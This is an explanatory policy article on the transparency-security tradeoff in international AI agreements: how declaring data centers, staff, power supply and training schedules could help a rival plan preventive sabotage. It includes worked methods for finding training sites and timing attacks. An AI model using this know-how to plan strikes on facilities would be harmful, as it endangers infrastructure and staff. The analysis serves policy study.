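# Disclosures about AI programs as targeting information for saboteurs

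## Why would a state disclose its AI program to a rival that might attack it?

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) know a good deal about each other's ambitions but much less about each other's work. A state that fears a rival's most advanced program may want to learn where its data centers are, who works on it, what it depends on and when it will train its next model. The rival may be willing to answer in order to calm that fear. Any such answer is a disclosure, whether it comes from a state or a company, and whether it goes to a foreign government, an international body, a regulator or the public. But a saboteur would ask much the same questions, so a disclosure meant to calm a rival can contain a good deal of targeting information, which is information that helps an attacker find, choose, time or assess an attack.

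A state that shows enough to prove its compliance with an AI agreement may believe that it has made itself less secure. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements that states might want.

### What there is to disclose

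A frontier AI program, one that builds the most capable models of its day, requires large physical facilities. It relies on data centers, buildings that house many specialized processors (AI chips) and the fast networks that let them work on a single calculation. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a site needs a large power supply and enough cooling equipment to match. During a training run, which takes weeks or months for a frontier model, the chips process an enormous body of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A comparatively small group of specialists designs the run, monitors it and repairs it when something fails.

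AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data, and that few firms can make the chips. They also think a large AI program is hard to hide, since satellite images easily reveal a large data center, and hard to protect. Building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not stop disloyal insiders or hackers.

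AI training may not stay concentrated in a few conspicuous sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will learn to spread the training of a large model over many smaller data centers with little loss of efficiency. They also write that a state's own satellites and spies can show it the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but do not give it reliable, detailed knowledge of what the chips are doing. Even today, a state can therefore find a rival's large data center without anyone's help and still not know whether the machines inside are answering customers' questions or training a system that would upset the balance of power. A disclosure could give a fearful state that information.

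### Why a rival might strike early

The temptation to attack grows as a program nears the AGI threshold, the disputed point at which it has, or will soon have, human-level general ability (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Hendrycks and colleagues think a program past that point might quickly reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This could happen through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. They give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The first state to reach superintelligence might gain what they call a strategic monopoly. For example, it might locate the submarines and mobile launchers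 on which its rivals' nuclear deterrent depends.

A state that has fallen behind in AI faces an intolerable threat whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI. If the leader loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, the leader can decide whether its rivals survive. Preventive sabotage, a cyber or physical attack meant to stop a program before it yields a decisive capability, can then look like the lesser evil.

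The reasoning predates AI. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found deterrence theory, considered a nation about to acquire an absolutely potent weapon for surprise attack. Whatever that nation intends, its rivals have a reason to act before it has the weapon, so even a peaceful government has a motive to show what it is and isn't building. Hendrycks and colleagues add two cases from the same period. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the cases are evidence that serious people are tempted by preventive attacks, but not that governments usually carry them out.

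Much of the argument also rests on forecasts. Nobody knows how fast AI-run research would go, and the leader's advantage might grow slowly and leave rivals able to catch up. But a preventive attacker acts on what it fears, and a government that cannot tell how far its rival has come may assume the worst, which gives the leader a reason to disclose more.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on that fear. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project, which is relatively easy to do, and that no government will make the attempt once all of them understand this. In their view, the great powers are already in this situation and should take care to preserve it.

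The attacks form a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, in which intelligence agencies collect details of a rival's projects from its developers' communications, devices and facilities. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers secretly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment. Overt cyberattacks go further and visibly disrupt data centers or the power plants that serve them. Kinetic attacks come next and use physical force, such as missiles or drones. Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary, although data centers did come under physical attack in 2026. If all of these failed, a state could still widen the conflict or threaten things unrelated to AI.

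The scheme depends on both sides staying vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the superpowers limited their missile defenses because a state protected by them might feel free to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want understandings that nobody will fortify large data centers. They would also place these sites far from cities so that an attack would spare the population, though an attack that kills few people is easier to order. Critics doubt that such threats would deter reliably, but the theory is relevant here because of the role it gives information.

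*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspection of its rival's AI program, so that it "need not rely on espionage alone" when judging whether sabotage is justified. The rival has a practical reason to agree, because showing that a facility is building nothing destabilizing removes the motive for disabling it. Disclosure can also protect ordinary data centers. An attacker who cannot tell a site that trains a dangerous model from one that runs a consumer chatbot may disable both, and openness about which is which lowers the risk of what the paper calls blanket sabotage. The paper cites as precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other members' territory to confirm that nobody was hiding missile deployments.

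Yet the same paper also describes how information helps an attacker. It places espionage on the lowest rung of escalation because espionage makes the higher rungs possible. Once states know "what to target", they may move on to covert sabotage. The paper suggests that states preparing cyberattacks identify a developer's projects and gather information on its scientists' professional activities. A government that wanted to prove its good faith might disclose much of this itself.

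Disclosure that protects ordinary data centers can also expose the others to attack. If a state with ten large sites opens nine of them to inspectors, who find only commercial services, those nine become safer but the tenth becomes conspicuous. An attacker who would once have had to disable all ten, with great effort and a high risk of war, can concentrate on that one. Hendrycks and colleagues appear to accept this. They write that information from inspections by AI systems, which would report little more than a verdict, could help confine a conflict to the disabling of AI programs and keep it from reaching whole populations. That may well be a gain for the world at large, but a government deciding whether to admit the inspectors will notice that their findings could guide an attack.

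### How to weigh a disclosed fact

Because one fact can serve both ends, the danger of disclosure has to be judged fact by fact. The useful measure is added targeting value, which is how much a disclosed fact improves an attacker's chance of success beyond what it already knew. If the attacker would succeed with probability *p*₀ on its existing knowledge and *p*₁ once it has the new fact, the added targeting value is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A fact can be indispensable to an attack and still have no added targeting value if the attacker already knows it. The address of a data center adds almost nothing for a government whose satellites have photographed the building, but the starting date of a decisive training run might add a great deal. The value also depends on who receives the fact, as a group without satellites or spies may learn much from a document that contains little that is new to a major intelligence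 service.

On the other side of the scale is reassurance, and states have several instruments for it:

- A declaration is a formal statement by a state of the sites, equipment or activities it has. Taken alone, it is only the state's word.
- Verification is the checking of such statements, and of promises, by inspection, records or technical means. Harack and colleagues define it broadly, as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Some of it is unilateral, through satellites and intelligence work. The cooperative kind needs a "Prover", who tries to demonstrate compliance, and a "Verifier", who weighs the evidence.
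- A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification or an exchange of data, that lowers suspicion between states without necessarily limiting what they may do. Rivals who cannot agree on any limit may still agree on one of these.

A vague declaration tells a saboteur little, but a suspicious rival has little reason to believe it. Verification makes the declaration credible by letting the rival see more, which may also help it choose targets. This trade-off is harder for AI than for many weapons because the dispute is usually over what a set of chips is computing. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today, though they think it possible after about five years of serious effort. Until then, a government has few ways to prove that it is not doing a certain kind of training without revealing a great deal else.

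### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two states to which this mainly applies, have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, relaying Chinese radio, described this as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. China objected there to American restrictions on its AI sector. The dialogue led to little beyond an understanding later that year that humans would keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

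That dialogue began in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to China's official version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. The trade outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no starting date, and that the governments had not made clear which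 incidents would justify using it or what information they would exchange.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told the same outlet that an alert might concern an autonomous AI agent that had gained unauthorized access to computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Even an accident report involves this tradeoff, because a warning detailed enough to be useful will often reveal details about the system that failed and the people who run it.

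On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, along with the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent afterwards said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment. UDN reported that the two sides had set the dialogue's next round for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described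 it as due that month.

These announcements don't require either government to declare its data centers, training runs or staff. Testing methods and accident reports are comparatively safe to exchange, and a rival learns little from them about how close the other side's program is to the AGI threshold.

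## Which facts would be disclosed, and what would each tell a saboteur?

Researchers have proposed AI agreements that would require governments to disclose far more than Washington and Beijing have offered each other. No government has adopted these proposals, but they contain the most detailed lists of what a state might have to declare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them from 2024 and 2025 and finds that most of the measures are slight variants of one another. The proposals focus on AI chips, which governments can count and inspect more easily than data or algorithms.

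One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a complete draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would collect the declarations. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but their text gives deadlines and lists of items, whereas other proposals give principles.

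Disclosing locations, staff, supplies and training schedules would help a saboteur with different steps of an attack: finding possible targets, choosing the one that matters, timing the attack and judging the damage.

### Where the data centers and chips are

Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. An early one, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), also relies on inspections, satellites and financial intelligence, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a registry would work. Each state reports where its AI data centers are, counts the chips in them and keeps the record up to date. Inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the chips is where the state reported. If chips might move between visits, cameras monitor them. Scher and Thiergart would rather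 track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to make several distant data centers work as one.

They also describe a less revealing method. A chip could exchange timed signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and the chip might disclose only its general location. But a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's position, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to prevent this were at least two years away. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so their treaty requires states to say where the chips are.

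Article V of the draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of these clusters that lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days.

The register would do very little to help an attacker find the largest data centers, since rival governments can probably see them already. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The register would therefore add most to a rival's knowledge of small sites, few of which are worth attacking unless the state has linked them together for a large run.

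The register's other columns are more useful for choosing among sites. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so an entry with many recent chips and fast links suggests a training site. The register could also help an attacker judge the damage after an attack. Under Article V, a broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, so a state that lost chips in an attack would have to document the loss before it could stop counting them.

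Harack and colleagues use location as an example of the transparency-security tradeoff. They accept that inspectors could check an agreement on chips much better if they could visit data centers and confirm that every chip is in its declared place. But armed forces that consider those chips crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where they all are. Even short of war, someone planning a cyberattack might benefit from knowing where the relevant hardware is. How severe the tradeoff is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and what the rival can discover on its own.

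Harack and colleagues suggest that businesses may mind much less than armies if others know exactly where their chips are. That is plausible for a bank or a retailer, but it fits frontier AI companies badly, because a government considering preventive sabotage would look first at their data centers, even if the military had never used them. Harack and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because special hardware might let a verifier monitor chips without learning where they are.

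Some researchers see the help a register gives an attacker as an advantage. Of the proposals compared, only that of Scher and colleagues would have states move their chips into a limited number of monitored facilities. One reason they give is that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A state that knows its rivals could quickly disable its chips has less reason to break the treaty. Article XII of the treaty accordingly lets members use cyber sabotage and military force against a project that aims at superintelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, also note in a footnote that knowing the locations of computing clusters could inform enforcement.

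The draft allows such attacks only if they are a last resort, rest on credible evidence and are proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what it hit and why. An Executive Council that includes the United States and China reviews each attack, but only afterwards. Since the council's decisions generally require consensus, an attacker with a seat could probably block a finding against itself. A state that submits an honest register therefore has to trust both its rival's good faith and its rival's judgment of the evidence.

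### Who does the work

Proposals ask for less information about people. Koopmanschap and Barten count two proposals that would monitor where researchers are employed, and four that would use interviews or other human sources. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on forbidden subjects or now worked on related ones, and would track their employment. They would also place auditors in selected high-risk organizations. The researcher's own government could supervise the interviews.

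The purpose is to detect secret research, which needs few chips and leaves little for a satellite to photograph. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run.

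For the first estimate, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors publicly listed for six prominent models, which came to 2,708, and then allowed for companies that publish no such lists. A foreign intelligence service can use the same lists, so disclosing names alone would do little to help it choose targets. A current list of roles and workplaces would help much more. If the few people who can rescue a failing training run all move to one data center, that data center probably matters more than others nearby. Staff records would therefore mainly help an attacker choose a site, though a sudden change in them may also help with timing. The records may also put the staff in danger, since attackers have killed scientists in other programs. Harack and colleagues note that the difficulty they describe for chips also arises when a state must make verifiable claims about the detailed activities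 of key personnel.

Baker and colleagues instead treat employees as sources who can reveal a violation, either by reporting it through a confidential whistleblower program or by giving inconsistent answers in interviews. Neither method requires a government to publish a staff list, but an interviewer has to know whom to ask for. To catch a lie about a training run, the verifier needs to interview the people who planned it, and their names and duties would be useful to an attacker.

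Under the draft treaty, the researchers officials track most closely are supposed to have stopped frontier work, so a record of their whereabouts would mostly describe people in other jobs. If two states exchanged the same records without agreeing to any limit, each would learn who works in the other's active program and where they are.

### What the program depends on

An AI program needs chips, power, cooling and replacements for equipment that fails. The verification proposals cover chips in detail and power in part, and there is little reason for them to cover cooling or replacements.

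Six of the eight proposals track chip production. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. This is practical because so few firms can make the chips. The industry's structure is common knowledge, so a state that confirms it reveals nothing new. But an outsider may not know how much stock a particular program holds or how long it could continue without deliveries.

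Chip movements are more sensitive. Article V requires at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, and for international transfers the sender and receiver must coordinate the route and custody with the Technical Body. The rule makes smuggling harder, but it also creates a record of where valuable equipment will be on a particular date, which a quarterly register does not provide.

Five of the eight proposals include monitoring of power consumption. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Someone who knows a site's power supply can therefore estimate the largest number of chips it can run, which helps an attacker choose a target. Article VII of the draft lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the ways to check what chips are doing, and Baker and colleagues propose physical sensors for a similar purpose. An attacker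 with access to continuous readings could time an attack by seeing when a site began to work at full load, and could check afterward whether it had stopped.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would reveal what kind of work a set of chips was doing if a capable state was trying to disguise it. A saboteur who relied on the readings would face the same problem as an inspector, and might mistake a busy commercial service for a training run. But the saboteur can probably tolerate more error, since it needs only a good guess and the inspector needs evidence that will convince a government.

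The draft treaty's rules on chips, their production and their use do not require an inventory of replacement cooling or electrical equipment. Such an inventory would help an attacker choose a target and judge the damage, because the supply of spare parts strongly affects how long a damaged site would stay shut. It would give a rival almost no reassurance, since having spare parts has no bearing on whether a state is training a forbidden model. A government can therefore leave this information out of a declaration without making the declaration less convincing, though keeping it from inspectors who are continuously on site would be harder.

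### When it trains

Four of the eight proposals would have an authority approve certain training runs before they start. The draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than China's DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A state must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve it in writing at the facility. During the run, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model, which would show the model's progress.

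An attacker could work out from this roughly when a run will end, as well as when it will start. If a run takes *C* operations on *N* chips that each perform *r* useful operations per second, it lasts *C*/(*N* × *r*) seconds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations, which implies that *r* is about 10¹⁵. Suppose a state gives notice of a run of 10²⁷ operations, and its register lists 100,000 H100s at the site. The run will last 10⁷ seconds, or almost four months, so someone who reads both documents can estimate the end date even though neither states it.

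Under the full treaty, this knowledge would be of little use to a saboteur. The largest permitted run would take 10,000 H100s little more than a day, and inspectors would already have judged it harmless. But Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical six-stage route to the treaty, and the order of the stages creates a danger. In the second stage, the United States and China tell each other in advance about major training runs. Each year they also confidentially disclose the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware these use, and the locations and capacities of the data centers. Limits on training come only in the third stage, so for some time each side would know when and where its rival meant to train its most powerful models, while both were still free to train a decisive one.

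The second stage is meant to build confidence, and it might. A government may be less alarmed if its rival tells it about a large run than if it discovers the run through spies. But frontier development tends to take several months, as Baker and colleagues note, so an early notice also gives the recipient months to act on it. Much would depend on whether the notice included evidence that the run was harmless, because a start date alone makes an attack easier to plan and gives the rival no reason to refrain.

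States could disclose some of this after the event. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a record of what its chips have done. A verifier repeats samples of the work on a trusted machine to test the record, then checks that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A record of last year's training would do little to help a saboteur time an attack this year. But it would also come too late for a rival that fears a decisive breakthrough, because the model would already exist.

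### What domestic rules ask for

Regulators have sought some of the same facts for domestic reasons. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the US Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, this applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. Companies that developed the most powerful models also had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against physical and cyber threats.

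In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on large clusters and on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including those planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. If the rule had taken effect, one American office would have held the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and advance notice of its largest training runs. The reports would have gone to the companies' own government, so a rival could have learned from them only through espionage or a leak. But a spy who obtained them would not have had to collect the facts from many companies.

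California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It does not require them to publish lists of data centers, staff or future training runs. Developers may also redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These provisions suit a public document, but they do little to reassure a foreign government that suspects the worst, because the company decides what to remove.

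Outside evaluators could see much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, the AI company he heads, to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later in September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor. Evaluators who work inside a company may learn which run matters most, who leads it and when it will finish. These facts would reach far fewer people than a published report would, but the arrangement reassures a foreign rival only if it trusts the evaluators. If the rival insisted on sending some of its own, the company would face the same problem as the draft treaty.

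### Why the facts are worth more together

In a hypothetical AI program, one of ten similar data centers will host the decisive training run, which will take three of the next twelve months. A rival knows all ten addresses and can attack one site in one month. For simplicity, we assume the attack succeeds only if it hits the right site during the run. Without more information, the rival has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right site and a three-in-twelve chance of picking a suitable month, which gives the attack a 2.5% chance of success.

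Three further disclosures might help a saboteur: the dates of the run, a staff list showing that several senior engineers have moved to site 7, and a supply record showing that site 7 has contracted for more power. Suppose the staff moves and the power contract are each six times as likely to appear at the decisive site as at any other. The odds that site 7 is decisive start at 1 to 9. Either clue alone raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the clues are independent, both together raise them to 36 to 9, or 80%.

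| What the rival knows besides the ten addresses | Chance of the right site | Chance of a suitable month | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Training dates | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Staff list | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Supply record | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Staff list and supply record | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| All three | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Each of the three disclosures has an added targeting value of 7.5 percentage points on its own, but together they add 77.5 points, rather than 22.5. The attack needs both the right place and the right time, so the two probabilities multiply, and the value of knowing one depends on how well the attacker knows the other. The dates add 7.5 points for a rival that can only guess at the site and 60 for one that is already 80% sure of it.

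An official who reviewed the three disclosures one at a time could reasonably approve each one and still give the rival a four-in-five chance. The government also has no way of knowing beforehand what its rival has already learned. If spies have already obtained the staff list and the supply record, a routine notice of training dates is the most dangerous document the government could disclose.

The example exaggerates in some respects. A rival that could disable all ten sites at once would not have to choose among them. One with lasting secret access to the program's computers could wait for the run to start and would not need the dates. The program might also move an interrupted run to another site, or spread it over several from the beginning, so no single target would be decisive. Each possibility makes some facts less useful without affecting the others.

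The example also assumes that the rival knows there are only ten sites, which is what verification is meant to establish. Harack and colleagues note that a state can easily show what it has but struggles to prove that it has nothing else, and that verifiers can reduce the doubt by accounting for as much as possible of a finite stock of chips. Baker and colleagues make the search for hidden data centers one of the four tasks of verification. The better inspectors do this work, the surer a government can be that no secret eleventh site exists. A saboteur who sees the same findings learns that the program has no hidden reserve to fall back on.

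Protecting the content of AI work does not solve this problem. Baker and colleagues use "confidentiality" to mean protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, and above all protecting it from theft. A verification system could keep every line of code secret and still reveal which site was working on a large run, when the run started and who was responsible for it.

The draft treaty would bring all of these facts together. Its safeguards bar inspectors from taking data out of a training facility and require reports on researchers to keep as much as possible confidential. But Article X obliges the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, so that each can reach its own conclusions. Each government could then combine the other's chip register, transfer notices, interview reports and training plans. While both kept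 to the treaty, there would be no decisive run to attack. But if one came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the other was cheating, it would already have most of the information it needed to plan an attack.

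## How much would a disclosure add to what attackers already know?

A rival can learn a great deal about a large data center without a declaration. Commercial satellites photograph the site, local officials issue permits for it, and its owner usually advertises it. A disclosed fact helps an attacker with targeting only if the attacker didn't already know it, so the danger of a disclosure depends largely on what is already public.

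### What satellites show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much commercial satellite images reveal about AI data centers. It covers only very large sites, with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Recent images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and older or coarser ones are often free.

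One of its two cases is a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Emirati company Khazna announced the project on 15 October 2024 as 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A picture from that May showed two fenced construction yards at the site, and one taken the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun. Khazna's later statements were less reliable. In April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. What looked like the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 for an initial phase, which fits the pictures much better.

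The other case is Colossus, a finished site in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI has about 200,000 AI chips. A large building with a flat, pale roof could be a warehouse, so the analyst identified the site from the equipment around it: electrical substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators and cooling units. The cooling units are especially useful because the heat a site can remove limits the power it can use. A method from the research institute Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and type of these units. Its estimate for Colossus is 200 to 500 megawatts, a wide range that includes the published figure of 300.

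Local residents have used such pictures too. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October showed 12.

The pictures reveal much less about what happens indoors. They do not show the number or type of chips, and an analyst can count cooling fans but cannot see how fast they turn. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are present, but little else. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Small ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and even a very large one may look too generic to recognize without a tip. For example, the two construction yards in the early picture of Ajman's desert meant little until Khazna announced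 what it was building.

Some of these limits may not last. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can show how a builder plans to arrange the equipment inside, which helps an analyst estimate capacity. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat in enough detail to distinguish large structures. The study leaves that technique to future research, but heat measurements might show both that a site exists and whether it is operating. Governments presumably have better sensors than a think tank can hire, and they do not publish what they can see.

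### What companies and officials publish

Outside researchers have already studied the largest American data centers. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, which opened in November 2025, covers more than a dozen of them. Epoch estimates each site's power, computing capacity and cost from satellite pictures, permits and company statements, and publishes the pictures with the main equipment labeled. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar data center model to businesses. Google publishes a directory of its own data centers, and several other directories collect addresses from news reports and permits. They vary in accuracy, and no public database covers every site.

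Official records are sometimes more exact than anything visible from above. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more. That notice was a better guide to the site's planned grid supply than a count of its cooling units. Company announcements are less reliable, because companies want to impress investors and customers. An attacker who believed Khazna's first schedule would have expected the Ajman site to be running more than a year too early.

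Other projects are harder for the public to follow. *Transparency*, a policy guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes how developers ask local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid officials to tell the public about a project. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement. Developers may also apply through shell companies so that residents do not learn who is behind the plan.

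These agreements restrain local officials, but a foreign intelligence service can still observe a data center by satellite, so it may know more about the site than nearby residents do. The agreements may still keep the service from learning one useful fact, the name of the company that will use the building.

### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data center. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but it is unclear whether Iran targeted it. According to AWS's account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes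 damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The strikes also disrupted bank payments and ride-hailing services in the region.

*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that drones hit AWS in Bahrain again in April. AWS groups its data centers into availability zones so that customers can keep working when one zone fails, but the damage affected more zones than its services could withstand. On 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering part of the data. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* says the losses were everything customers had stored only in one UAE zone or in Bahrain. Recovery in two other UAE zones was still incomplete after six months. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or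 surviving copies.

Iran also threatened sites it had not hit. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American technology companies legitimate targets and accused them of helping to plan and track military targets, according to MGR Online's *วิเคราะห์คำขู่ "อิหร่าน" เล็งทำลายศูนย์ข้อมูล AI สตาร์เกต 30,000 ล้านดอลล์ใน UAE* (2026). Three days later it released a video about Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. International Business Times UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that a military spokesman threatened such facilities with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States struck Iranian power plants.

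The video zoomed in on a map of apparently empty desert, captioned with a boast that Iran could see what Google had hidden. It then showed a night view of the whole complex, which Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'* describes as simulated. Free satellite pictures are often old, so the empty map does not prove that Google hid anything. The project's backers had also announced it in May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the UAE, so Iran did not need to discover it.

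By September the UAE was quietly revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to six unnamed people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Stan (2026) summarizes the revised plan in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* as a network of smaller, hardened sites replacing a single campus of ten square miles. Iran repeated its warning in October, when *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from its state broadcaster Press TV, named American data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables in the region as at risk if the United States attacked again.

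Data centers also became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In September Russia struck several in Kyiv, along with telephone companies' offices and facilities. Chris Stokel-Walker describes one of these attacks in a *Scientific American* article that Interfax-Ukraine published as *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*. The attack, on 23 September, destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data center but affected only about one in 20 customers, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

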